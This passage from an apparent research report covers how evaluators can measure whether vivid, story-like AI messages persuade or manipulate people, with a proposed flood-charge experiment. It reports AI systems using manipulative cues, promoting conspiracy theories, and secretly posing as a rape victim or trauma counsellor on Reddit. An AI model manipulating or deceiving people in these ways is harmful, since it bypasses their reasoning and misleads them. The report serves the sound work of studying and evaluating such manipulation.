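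Leah's story is in plain view, so it isn't subliminal in the usual sense. It could still count as purposefully manipulative, a term the Act doesn't define. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the example of a system that uses background sounds or images to make people anxious, to the point of significant harm. The guidelines also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, and techniques a system learns in training without anyone intending it. They count misdirection as a subliminal technique, meaning drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, which is close to Noggle's worry about attention.

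The third condition excludes lawful persuasion. The European Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options and their risks and benefits. A chatbot that told the woman about Leah, the 1 in 10,000 figure and the 50 days of migraine would probably be legally safe. Leaving out the figure and the migraine days would be riskier, even if everything the chatbot said was true. The Commission suggests using consumer law as a guide, and under that law accurate information can count as misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

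Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The Commission looks at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A few more headaches would probably not be enough. If the tablet instead prevented epileptic seizures, and the woman stopped taking it and died, the harm would clearly be significant, even though the chatbot's story was identical.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly for that reason, the Commission wants courts and regulators to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

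An evaluator can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a system would. Akbulut and colleagues tested for smaller harms partly for this reason and partly because small harms to many people could add up to a large one for society. They measured propensity as well as efficacy because they consider trying to bypass someone's reasoning harmful in itself.

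## How can vividness and immersion be measured?

Researchers measure the message and the reader separately, and an evaluator needs both kinds of measure to connect vivid wording with its effects. A program can find every emotional word in a message but can't measure whether anyone felt anything, and readers who report that a message moved them may not know which words did it.

### Scoring the words

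The simplest way to score a message's vividness is to average the concreteness ratings of its words. In 2014, Marc Brysbaert, Amy Beth Warriner and Victor Kuperman published people's ratings of how concrete about 40,000 English words are, with "fridge" rated high and "justice" rated low. Averaging these ratings takes little computation and gives the same score every time, but it doesn't account for how the words fit together. An insurance inventory that lists a carpet, a fridge and a passport could score higher than the flood scene, even though it wouldn't lead readers to picture the water.

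Emotion lists also rely on people's ratings of words. "Amazing" and "beneficial" are both praise, but people rate "amazing" as more emotional. Using such ratings, Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018) found in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language* that people trying to persuade others chose more emotional words without being asked to. In one experiment, people kept using emotional appeals even when these might backfire. The researchers concluded that people have learned to associate emotion with persuasion. Emotional wording is therefore better evidence that someone is trying to persuade than that they are succeeding. AI systems may have picked up the same habit from human writing, in which case they will use more emotional words whenever a user asks them to persuade.

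### The Persuasion Index

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, combine many word lists into one program. It scores English text on 15 dimensions, which they group under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: to reason, to the speaker's character and to emotion. The dimensions are made up of 55 narrower features, and the program scores a text in three steps:

1. It searches for words or patterns that match each feature. Some of the lists are standard ones, such as Brysbaert's concreteness ratings. For others, the researchers chose a few words, had GPT-5.4-mini suggest more, and screened the suggestions.
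2. It turns the number of matches per 100 words, r, into a score between 0 and 1, using the formula 1 − e^(−0.5r). Two matches per 100 words give 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so extra matches count for less and less. Rarer features simply score 1 if they are present and 0 if they aren't.
3. It averages the features in each dimension.

Vividness is not one of the 15 dimensions. Concrete words and the use of "you" count towards "specificity", which Gong and colleagues class as an appeal to reason. Emotional words count towards "sentiment". Personal pronouns, direct address and rhetorical questions count towards "engagement", which is meant to pick up wording that draws readers in. To measure vividness, an evaluator would have to combine parts of all three, then check the result against readers' own ratings of vividness.

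The scores are consistent. When the researchers split the word lists in half and scored the same texts with each half, the dimension scores correlated at 0.97. They also showed people pairs of texts, one scoring high on a dimension and one scoring low, without saying which was which. People agreed with the program in 86% of 289 comparisons. But texts with high and low scores are easy to tell apart, and two versions of the same flood warning might differ much less.

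The index is worse at predicting persuasion. Gong and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the scores and tested it on four datasets. In one, it picked the argument that people had judged more convincing 77.5% of the time. In another, based on ratings of argument quality, it was right 59% of the time. In the two that recorded changes of opinion, it was right 58.5% and 53.3% of the time. The published results imply that only about a third of the cases in that last dataset counted as persuasion, so always answering "not persuaded" would have been right about 67% of the time.

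Texts that scored higher on engagement were, if anything, slightly less persuasive in all four datasets. Gong and colleagues caution against concluding that stories don't work, because pronouns and rhetorical questions may be poor indicators of what happens in a reader's mind.

They also suggest that researchers could use the index to check experimental messages without recruiting participants. It could help confirm that two versions are equally polite or cite the same number of sources. But it can't replace a treatment check, which has to show that readers found one version more vivid.

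### Rating whole passages

Human raters can judge a passage as a whole. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) used such ratings to study storytelling on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

The researchers chose 620 posts and comments from discussions with a lot of storytelling. Seven students marked which ones contained a story and rated several features of each from 1 to 5. Two of these features describe how the story is built. Agency is whether clear characters drive the action, and event sequencing is how events follow each other in time. The other features describe the story's likely effect on a reader. Curiosity comes from hints about the past that leave out details, suspense from hints about what will happen next, and surprise from unexpected information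 that makes the reader revise what she thought.

Nabhani and colleagues then trained small language models to reproduce the ratings and tested them on 124 held-out texts. They used the models to score 963,253 comments and tested whether higher-scoring comments were more likely to earn a delta, adjusting for length and for differences between the people involved.

In the table, rater consistency runs from 0 to 1 and describes the average rating from three or four raters. Accuracy is how often the trained model agreed with the raters on whether a feature was present. The odds ratios for strength compare comments one standard deviation apart on a feature. The odds ratios for presence compare comments with and without the feature.

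| Feature | Rater consistency | Model accuracy | Odds ratio, strength | Odds ratio, presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.67 | 82% | 1.82 | 2.05 |
| Suspense | 0.72 | 77% | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Surprise | 0.70 | 76% | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| Event sequencing | 0.83 | 87% | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Agency | 0.85 | 84% | 1.03 | 1.17 |

One rater alone would be much less consistent. By a standard formula, a single person's curiosity ratings would have a consistency of about 0.34, and an evaluator would need about 18 raters to reach 0.9. The students also agreed only moderately on what counts as a story (0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some students were stricter than others throughout, so their disagreements weren't random.

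Curiosity had the strongest link with persuasion. The result for surprise depended on how the researchers scored it. Comments with some surprise earned more deltas than those with none, but stronger surprise was associated with fewer deltas. The researchers think too much surprise may interrupt a reader's engagement. Alternatively, the scores for curiosity, suspense and surprise may overlap too much for the analysis to separate them reliably.

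These are correlations, and the comparison may make stories look more persuasive than they are. The researchers removed comments by moderators, system accounts and deleted users, but the rest probably include many quick replies and asides that weren't meant to change the poster's mind. Almost none of those would contain a story or earn a delta, so the correlation may arise partly because serious attempts to persuade are more likely to do both. Two earlier studies of the forum found weaker links between stories and deltas.

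Gong and colleagues also used data from ChangeMyView, but their engagement score showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. The two studies compared different sets of comments and measured different things. A comment full of "you" and rhetorical questions may arouse no curiosity, so an evaluator who relied on only one measure could easily draw the wrong conclusion about immersion.

### Language models as judges

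A language model can rate thousands of messages for a few dollars and, unlike a word list, can distinguish a list of objects from a scene. In the ARGUS study, the small trained models did better at rating stories than two general-purpose Llama models that were given only written instructions. Those Llama models date from 2024, and current models may do better.

Evaluators should test a model judge on the specific quality it will rate. In *MMPERSUADE*, Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate how far one speaker agreed with the other, and its ratings correlated at 0.87 with those of human raters on 104 examples. That is a good result for agreement, which speakers often state outright, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o can judge how vivid a message would seem to a person.

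### Asking readers what they experienced

The usual measure of immersion is the Transportation Scale, Green and Brock's 15-item questionnaire. Appel, Gnambs and colleagues (2015), in *The Transportation Scale*, tested it on 179 people from a British research panel, who read either a shortened "Murder at the Mall" or a story about a dying man's last Christmas. Its reliability, meaning how closely people's answers to the different items correlated, was 0.89 for the murder story and 0.85 for the Christmas story, where 1 is perfect. A single general factor accounted for about 70% of the variation in total scores, which supports adding the answers into one score.

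Some items contributed little to the general factor, such as whether the story was relevant to the reader's everyday life (0.11 for one story and −0.01 for the other). This makes sense, since people can become absorbed in stories that have nothing to do with them. An evaluator therefore has to measure psychological closeness separately, and the experiments with the As-If Machine suggest that this is worth doing.

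Because 15 items are too many for some studies, researchers had been making their own shorter versions, some with only three items, which made results hard to compare. Appel and colleagues therefore chose six items for a standard short form. These ask whether readers:

- could see themselves in the scene
- were mentally involved in the story
- wanted to know how it ended
- felt emotionally affected
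- had a vivid image of one main character
- had a vivid image of another

They tested the short form on three further samples, 678 people in all, and found support for its reliability and validity.

Half of the short form's items are about imagery, so a message could score fairly high by giving readers clear pictures even if they weren't absorbed. The short form is also written for stories with characters, but the only character in the flood scene is "you", and many chatbot conversations have none. Researchers can drop or reword the character items, but then the published reliability figures may no longer apply.

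To measure imagery alone, an evaluator can analyse the imagery items separately or ask people how clearly they pictured a particular event. Questionnaires about people's general ability to picture things can show whether a message worked differently on people with strong and weak imaginations, but they can't replace these measures. The answers are self-reports, and one person may call an image "very clear" that another would call "faint". Random assignment evens out such differences between groups, but it can't correct for people who report a strong image because they think the researcher wants one.

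### Counting objections

Researchers usually measure counterarguing by asking people to list their thoughts, which relies on memory. People may forget an objection before they write it down or think of a new one while writing. Green and Brock found that the method also works badly for stories.

Researchers can also count the objections people type during a conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI system and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. It was instructed to argue against each participant's initial view.

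People who thought they were talking to an AI system disagreed less openly, used fewer negations and words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that an AI system can't change its mind, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for their own view, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

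The AI system's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the system could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer. That may be why AI labels didn't make texts more persuasive in the experiments by Chu and Liu and by Gallegos and colleagues, where people had nobody to argue with.

If people type fewer objections to a chatbot that tells vivid stories than to a human persuader, the stories may not be the reason. Tomaino's explanation doesn't involve immersion. Counting typed objections also misses the ones people keep to themselves, and someone who stops typing may be absorbed, bored or unconvinced.

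### Body signals

Body signals don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit, and they can be recorded without interrupting a story, but they are hard to interpret. Correa, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience*, recorded brain activity and heartbeats from 49 people watching a storyteller on video. In the story, a powerful man attacks a young night cleaner, and a man with a mental disability rescues her. There were two versions, one with a fairer ending. Afterwards, people could give up to $40 of their pay to a related charity. Seventeen did, giving $6.74 on average.

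The researchers looked for signs of attention, emotion, empathy and imagery. They measured imagery by a slow brain rhythm at the back of the head, which earlier work had found to weaken when people imagine sights or movements. Neither this rhythm nor the signals for attention and empathy differed between people who donated and people who didn't, but heart-rate variability did. The ratio of its slow changes to its fast ones, which the researchers link to the regulation of emotion, averaged 1.56 among donors and 2.5 among non-donors.

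That difference could be due to chance. The researchers tested a dozen signals, and if these were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive. They also report that body signals explained 88% of the variation in how much people gave, a figure they reached by fitting 19 combinations of signals to 49 people, most of whom gave nothing. When they added personality and people's reactions to the story, the model explained less, which suggests the method was unstable. All the researchers worked for the company that makes the headset.

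The study had no group without a story and didn't use the Transportation Scale, so it can't show that the story caused the donations or that any signal tracks immersion. A pounding heart can come from suspense, anger or caffeine. For now, body signals are more useful as a supplement to questionnaires than as a replacement.

### Can simulated participants stand in for people?

Simulated participants are cheap, but the evidence so far suggests that they respond differently from people, especially to emotion.

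*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, where one reply in each pair had earned a delta, which marks a reply that changed someone's view, and the other hadn't. Eight language models played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their mind. They were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models agreed with each other much more than with people, so averaging several models wouldn't solve the problem.

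Replies that appealed only to emotion had changed people's minds 42% of the time, but the models accepted just 24% of them. A test that uses models in place of people could therefore underestimate how persuasive emotional messages are. The 42% figure is rough because it comes from only about 60 replies. Emotional appeals also aren't necessarily vivid.

Some researchers track people's beliefs during a conversation to try to build better simulators. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, people rated their agreement with a claim after every message from GPT-5. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their ratings, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then went partway back. People whose conversations contained more emotional appeals were more likely to be in the second group. But in a separate analysis of 32 conversations, emotional appeals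 were not clearly linked to the overall change in belief.

Ratings after every message could help an evaluator see whether a belief jumps just after a vivid scene. But a question in the middle of a story may break the reader's absorption. The researchers also warn that repeated questions may encourage people to stick to their earlier answers.

They used these data to test a simulated person with an explicit network of beliefs. A language model breaks each message into claims, a program updates the network, and the model writes a reply. A language-model judge rated how human the conversations seemed, giving the simulated person 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary language model playing a person 65.

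Having a model judge whether simulated people seem human is a weak test, and this simulator can't reveal much about emotion. The researchers decided in advance whether each simulated person would respond to logic, emotion or authority, so a strong reaction to an emotional message would only reflect that setting. They acknowledge that the simulator leaves out many of the social and emotional ways people persuade each other.

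Simulators that process images don't solve the problem either. Qiu and colleagues tried to persuade six such models in 450 scenarios, such as choosing a local café over Starbucks. They scored success from 0 to 1, giving more credit when a model agreed earlier and more firmly. In the shopping scenarios, GPT-4o scored 0.28 with text alone, 0.36 with text and a written description of an image, and 0.45 with the image or video itself.

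The images also added information. The café picture showed a friendly barista and a chain shop full of bored customers, and a shopper could reasonably consider both. Pictures that make a message more persuasive to a model also may not make it more persuasive to people. In the experiment by Genç and colleagues, donations were smaller after pictures, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

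Even a simulator that matched people's changes of opinion exactly might not capture the effect of imagery. Suppose the vivid flood warning moved people by 6 points and the plain one by 4. A simulator might predict both figures because it had learned that longer messages persuade more, since the vivid warning is longer. It would then be wrong about a short vivid message and a long plain one.

A tougher test would be to predict what happens when people find it harder to form images, as in the experiments on product warnings and the invented illness. A simulator that had captured the role of imagery should be able to predict the results of similar experiments that weren't in its training data, even if it couldn't picture anything itself.

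## How should an evaluator test for an effect of vividness?

The most direct test is a randomized, claim-matched comparison in which an AI system writes both the plain and the vivid messages. None of the AI studies described so far has done exactly this, so the design below is a proposal, though most of its parts come from those studies.

### Four messages and a control group

Suppose the council wants residents of the flood-prone street to pay £40 a year towards a flood barrier. An AI system writes four messages in favour of the charge. Two make three factual claims each, and two make twelve each. Within each pair, one message is plain and the other vivid. This is a factorial design, which includes every combination of the two factors, vividness and argument content. A fifth group, the control, reads something unrelated to floods. Without this group, an evaluator who found equal scores for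 the plain and vivid messages couldn't tell whether both had worked or neither had.

All four messages should be the same length. AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters when researchers held them to human length and speed, so a difference in length could easily hide a small effect of vividness. But in a 200-word message, twelve claims get about 17 words each, which leaves little room for vivid detail. The vivid message with twelve claims may therefore be less vivid than the one with three, and an evaluator could mistake the effect of cramped writing for an effect of argument content. To detect this, the treatment check should compare the plain and vivid versions separately at three claims and at twelve.

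The two versions also have to be equally accurate. If the vivid version contained an extra falsehood, the falsehood alone might make it more persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when told to give only accurate information.

An evaluator could produce the messages in four steps:

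1. Write a list of claims and fact-check them.
2. Have the AI system write a plain message from the list, then a vivid version of it.
3. Ask people outside the experiment to read one version and write down what it told them about floods. If readers of the vivid version learn something extra, such as that nobody warned the household, add that fact to the plain version or cut it from the vivid one.
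4. Ask other people to rate how vivid, clear and believable each message is, and keep the pairs that differ only in vividness.

Evaluators should also tell all participants the same thing about who wrote the messages, because Tomaino found that people argue less with a partner they believe is an AI system.

### A worked example

The invented figures below are each group's average support for the charge on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group's average is 50.

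| | Plain | Vivid | Gain from vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few claims | 53 | 56 | 3 |
| Many claims | 59 | 60 | 1 |
| Gain from more claims | 6 | 4 | |

The main effect of vividness is the average of its two gains, (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 points. The main effect of argument content is (6 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5 points. The interaction is the difference between the two gains from vividness, 1 − 3 = −2 points, so vividness adds less here when a message makes many claims.

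An ordinary evaluation would let the system write as it liked. If the system wrote the vivid message with many claims, the evaluator would report an effect of 10 points without learning that the same claims in plain wording would have achieved 9. The factorial design also shows that, in this example, vividness adds more to the message with few claims (3 points) than to the one with many (1 point), which would be worrying in a system that lacks good arguments. If the gains had been reversed, a better explanation might be that the images helped people take in the arguments.

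A negative interaction can also come from the scale, since people who already answer 95 out of 100 can't move up by much. Ashkinaze and colleagues had a related problem in their first experiment, where answers to two attitude questions changed so little that they couldn't tell whether the program had failed or the questions had missed its effect. In their second experiment, they used seven sliders from 0 to 100, covering the issue's importance, spending and willingness to oppose cuts.

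### What to record

| Outcome | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Support for the charge, before and after | Other persuasion studies use it, so results are comparable |
| Estimated probability | "Of 1,000 homes like yours, how many flood each year?" | It has a correct answer (10), so an error is visible |
| Confidence | How sure people are of that estimate | People may become surer of a wrong number without changing it |
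| Costly choice | Giving part of a bonus to a flood-relief charity | People may change their opinion but not act on it |
| Counterarguing | Objections that people type or list | Absorbed readers may think of fewer |
| Delayed repeat | The same questions a month later | Vivid and plain messages may fade at different speeds |
| Repeat after correction | The same questions after reading the opposing case | An image may outlast the facts that put it in perspective |

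Asking people how likely a flood is matters most for deciding whether an effect is a fault, because it helps to distinguish caring more about a flood from believing that one is more likely. The evaluator should also ask how bad a flood would be, how clearly people pictured it and how close it felt.

Small bonuses make it cheap to test how much real money people will give up, but the results are hard to interpret. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that participants in the Save the Children experiment were deciding about fractions of a pound and may treat larger sums differently. For the same cost as giving everyone £1, an evaluator could give one participant in a hundred a £100 bonus and ask everyone beforehand how much they would donate if they won.

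Measuring opinions again after a few weeks is practical. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version raised opinions of social media by 0.17 SDs, and a difference of 0.10 SDs remained three weeks later. The number of people in the analysis fell from 2,922 to 2,504, so an evaluator should recruit more people than the follow-up needs. If the vivid message upsets people and more of them drop out than in the comparison group, the remaining groups will no longer be alike.

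Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the conspiracy beliefs their models had induced. An evaluator could test whether corrections work as well against a vivid message as against a plain one. Since every claim in the flood messages is true, the correction would consist of the case against the barrier and a description of a typical flood. The evaluator could show it to a random half of participants immediately and to the rest after the follow-up, to measure how the messages' effects fade without it.

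With seven outcomes, an evaluator has up to a 30% chance of at least one false positive if the outcomes are unrelated and vividness does nothing. A sensible evaluator would name two in advance as the main test, probably attitude and estimated probability, and treat the others as supporting evidence.

### Does the model choose vivid scenes unasked?

So far, the evaluator has told the model how to write. To test propensity separately, the evaluator would give the model only a goal, such as winning support for the flood charge, and count how often it describes vivid scenes. The evaluator should also have the same model explain the charge to other people without trying to persuade them. Some models may write vividly whatever the task, and the comparison shows how much more often the model does so when its goal is to persuade.

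These conversations should involve real people. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, Gemini used manipulative cues more often in synthetic dialogues than with human participants, probably because simulated people behave differently. Before relying on their language-model judge, the researchers tested it on 499 responses, using 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers and others from experts and their own team. A judge of vividness would need a similar check, because theirs did not cover imagery.

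The evaluator can multiply the change in propensity by efficacy to estimate how much support a goal adds through vividness. Suppose the model describes a vivid scene in 10% of conversations when it is only explaining and in 40% when it has a goal, and that a scene adds 2 points of support. The goal then adds about 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points through vividness. This estimate is rough because the model may use vivid scenes mainly with people likely to respond to them.

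*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues for counting persuasion attempts even when they seem to fail, because they may still create doubt or work on vulnerable people who were not in the test. This argument is convincing for lies and threats but weaker for vividness, which is often harmless. A count of vivid scenes would be more informative if the evaluator also recorded whether each scene was true and typical.

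### How many people, and how many messages?

By a standard rule, an experiment with two groups needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold. The 16 is rounded up from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, where 1.96 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance.

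For a d of 0.2, the rule gives 400 people per group, and for 0.1 it gives 1,600. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. In the worked example, vividness adds 2 points. If answers have an SD of 30 points, d is 2 ÷ 30, or about 0.067, and each group needs about 3,500 people.

The factorial design somewhat reduces the number of people needed, because both vivid messages count towards the vivid side of the comparison. The evaluator needs about 1,750 people per message, or 7,000 in all, plus the control group. Detecting the interaction of −2 points would take about 28,000 people. An interaction is a difference between two differences, each measured on half the sample, so its margin of error is twice that of the overall effect of vividness. Most evaluators won't be able to afford a sample that large, and should treat the interaction as a rough indication.

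Asking for people's opinions beforehand greatly reduces the number of people a study needs. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones removes 64% of the variation, so a study that would have needed 7,000 people needs about 2,500. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that such savings are realistic. With 2,566 people and no adjustment, its main estimate would have had a standard error of about 0.04 SDs. The reported standard error is 0.018, about what an unadjusted study would get with five times as many people. Ashkinaze and colleagues had roughly 300 to 340 people per group, enough to detect effects of about 0.22 SDs. They had only about an even chance of detecting the 0.16 SD effect they found for science funding.

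Some differences between messages are too small to be worth trying to detect. Hölbling and colleagues pooled comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take 40,000 people per group.

The number of messages may matter even more than the number of people, because the effect of vividness varies widely from one pair of messages to another. The range given earlier for a new study's effect, from −0.34 to 0.98, implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.33. With that much variation, detecting an average effect of 0.2 would take about 22 pairs of messages, and detecting an average of 0.1 would take nearly 90, even with unlimited participants. The experiments behind that range used a dozen ways of making messages vivid, so effects should vary less among pairs that one system writes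 by one method. If they varied a third as much, ten pairs would be enough to detect an average of 0.1.

Thirty sets of four messages, spread over several topics, would be a reasonable compromise. Using several topics matters because the As-If Machine raised support much more for satellite security than for science funding. The analysis should treat the sets as a sample of what the system could have written. Otherwise, the result could depend on one scene that happened to work well.

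The cost is high but not prohibitive. Paying 7,000 readers £9 an hour for ten minutes each would cost £10,500, excluding recruitment fees and follow-ups. Checking 120 messages by hand may take more effort than recruiting the readers.

### Doesn't rewriting a message change its meaning?

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* reports how well eight language models added emotional appeal to fallacious arguments. Annotators judged that the models increased the emotional appeal in 94% of cases and preserved the reasoning in 89%. An evaluator would therefore have to discard about one rewrite in nine because its reasoning had changed.

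The two versions in a claim-matched comparison should also contain the same evidence as well as the same reasoning. One original argument in that study is that paranormal activity is real because the speaker has experienced it. The storytelling version adds that the speaker and some friends explored a reportedly haunted hotel and "captured some compelling evidence". The argument has the same form, but the reader now has another piece of evidence, however poor. To detect such differences, evaluators should ask readers to list the facts they take from each version. Many readers should also rate vividness, since annotators' ratings of emotional appeal correlated with each other at only 0.2. With that correlation, about 16 raters are needed for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8.

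Models also make changes nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, asked to alter only a text's sentiment, nearly always corrected its typos as well. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of good spelling. The paper's solution is to rewrite twice. To test vividness, an evaluator would have the model make a plain message vivid, then make that vivid version plain again. The evaluator would discard the original and compare the two rewrites, which both have the model's spelling and polish.

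The method works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Corrected typos meet that condition, but extra claims may not. If the model adds a fact when it writes the scene and deletes it when it removes the scene, the two rewrites will still differ in content. Reber and colleagues developed the method to study reward models, programs that score chatbots' replies, and their proof assumes that the unwanted changes simply add to or subtract from the score. People's reactions may not follow that pattern. Rewriting twice is useful, but the evaluator still has to check the claims.

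### Conversations don't follow a script

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from conversations, which are much harder to match than written messages. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out that each reply depends on what the person has just said, so every conversation develops differently. Researchers usually write a short prompt and can't directly control what the model does next. Wardle and colleagues conclude that experiments alone can't show how this kind of persuasion works, and recommend studying transcripts too.

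That is a good reason to begin with fixed messages, where a match is possible, and then move on to conversations. In the conversations, one model could draft each reply from the checked list of claims, and another could make the draft plain or vivid before the participant sees it. Velez and colleagues similarly used a second model to judge whether their chatbot had raised its subject naturally. When the second model judged the closing paragraph of a reply to be forced, the platform removed that paragraph before the participant saw it.

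The content of the conversations would still diverge. A person who has just pictured water in the kitchen may ask about insurance, and the chatbot may answer with claims that don't come up in the plain conversation. The evaluator should count the claims afterwards and report any difference. Adjusting for that difference could mislead, because the vividness may have caused the extra claims. The conversation test therefore measures the whole effect of a vivid style, including the questions it prompts, while the test with fixed messages measures only the effect of the wording.

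### Protecting participants

A test of vivid messages may upset people, and an evaluator has to limit this without making the messages too dull to test. Participants should know before they agree that they may read an upsetting description, and should be able to stop at any point with full pay. If the messages describe a flood, people who have lived through one should get a different topic. An evaluator can also begin with mild scenes and continue to stronger ones only if the first readers report little distress. Leaving out the people most likely to be hurt also leaves out those whom a vivid message might affect most, so the result probably underestimates the effect on them, and the evaluator should say so in the report.

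An evaluator should also tell participants what the study was for. Akbulut and colleagues ended their study with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people had understood. As a further safeguard, an evaluator could use the correction that Costello and colleagues tested, then measure participants' beliefs again to see whether it had worked.

Wardle and colleagues describe two more risks of conversations. People who resist an argument may become more attached to their original belief, and transcripts can contain personal disclosures. A chatbot that describes illness or loss will probably prompt more disclosures, so the evaluator should remove identifying details before sharing any data.

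### Would the result hold outside the laboratory?

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects found in experiments have not shown up in the world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the November 2026 US midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli calls persuasion in experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention and may not hold strong views. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

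The election results are weak evidence because many things influence voters, and an advertisement made with AI is very different from a conversation with a chatbot. The low reply rate is stronger evidence, but it shows that people ignored the chatbots, not that those who replied were hard to persuade.

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is much stronger evidence. After four weeks of ordinary use, their chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) for eight weeks, whenever the subject fit the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 SDs, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 SDs. Four in ten people never encountered the argument. Among those who did, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SDs, perhaps because the chatbot usually raised the subject in passing. Sentences mentioning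 it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive one.

An evaluator could not realistically measure the effect of vividness in such a setting. In the worked example, the vivid messages had an average effect of 8 points relative to the control group, and vividness accounted for a quarter of that. A quarter of 0.034 SDs is 0.0085 SDs, and detecting an effect that small would take about 220,000 people per group. Laboratory experiments are the only practical way to isolate the effect of vividness, but their results apply to people who are already reading the messages. Estimating the effect on a whole population also requires knowing how often people see such messages.

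Linch describes some evidence in the other direction. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and the accounts did better than about 98% of human users. Some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, so invented personal testimony may have helped, though nobody compared it with the same arguments in plain form. The researchers didn't ask the forum's users for consent, and an evaluator shouldn't copy them. People visit that forum to hear arguments, much as they open a companion chatbot to talk. Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, and the gap between the laboratory and the real world may be narrower when people have chosen the conversation.

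Paying people to read every word also removes any effect vividness has on attention. An evaluator could add a group who receive full pay even if they leave early, and record how long they stay. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each message, since the people who stay with a vivid message may differ from those who stay with a plain one.

Results may not transfer between countries either. Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes in India with those in the UK and the US and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons.

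### A minimum version

An evaluator who lacks the resources for any of this could add a small test to an existing study. The one by Akbulut and colleagues would work well because the researchers have published relevant materials and the control group already reads fixed cards. In the health studies, the cards were vivid first-person reviews of a food supplement. The evaluator would write a plain set with the same claims from the same invented reviewers, and randomly assign each card reader to one set or the other. For example, "I was walking through a thick fog" would become "I was groggy the next morning".

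The participants would answer two extra questions, one on how clearly they pictured the side effects and one on how many users in 100 they thought would have them. The existing questions about preference and bonus money would stay the same. To measure propensity, the evaluator would have a tested judge score the stored Gemini conversations for vividness, which needs no new participants.

Each of the three topics had roughly 1,100 card readers across the three countries. Splitting them in half would give about 560 per version, enough to detect a difference of 0.17 SDs. Doubling the number of card readers would lower the detectable difference to 0.12 SDs. People wrote the original cards, so this would test human wording. If the evaluator wants to learn about Gemini, Gemini should write both versions from the same list of claims.
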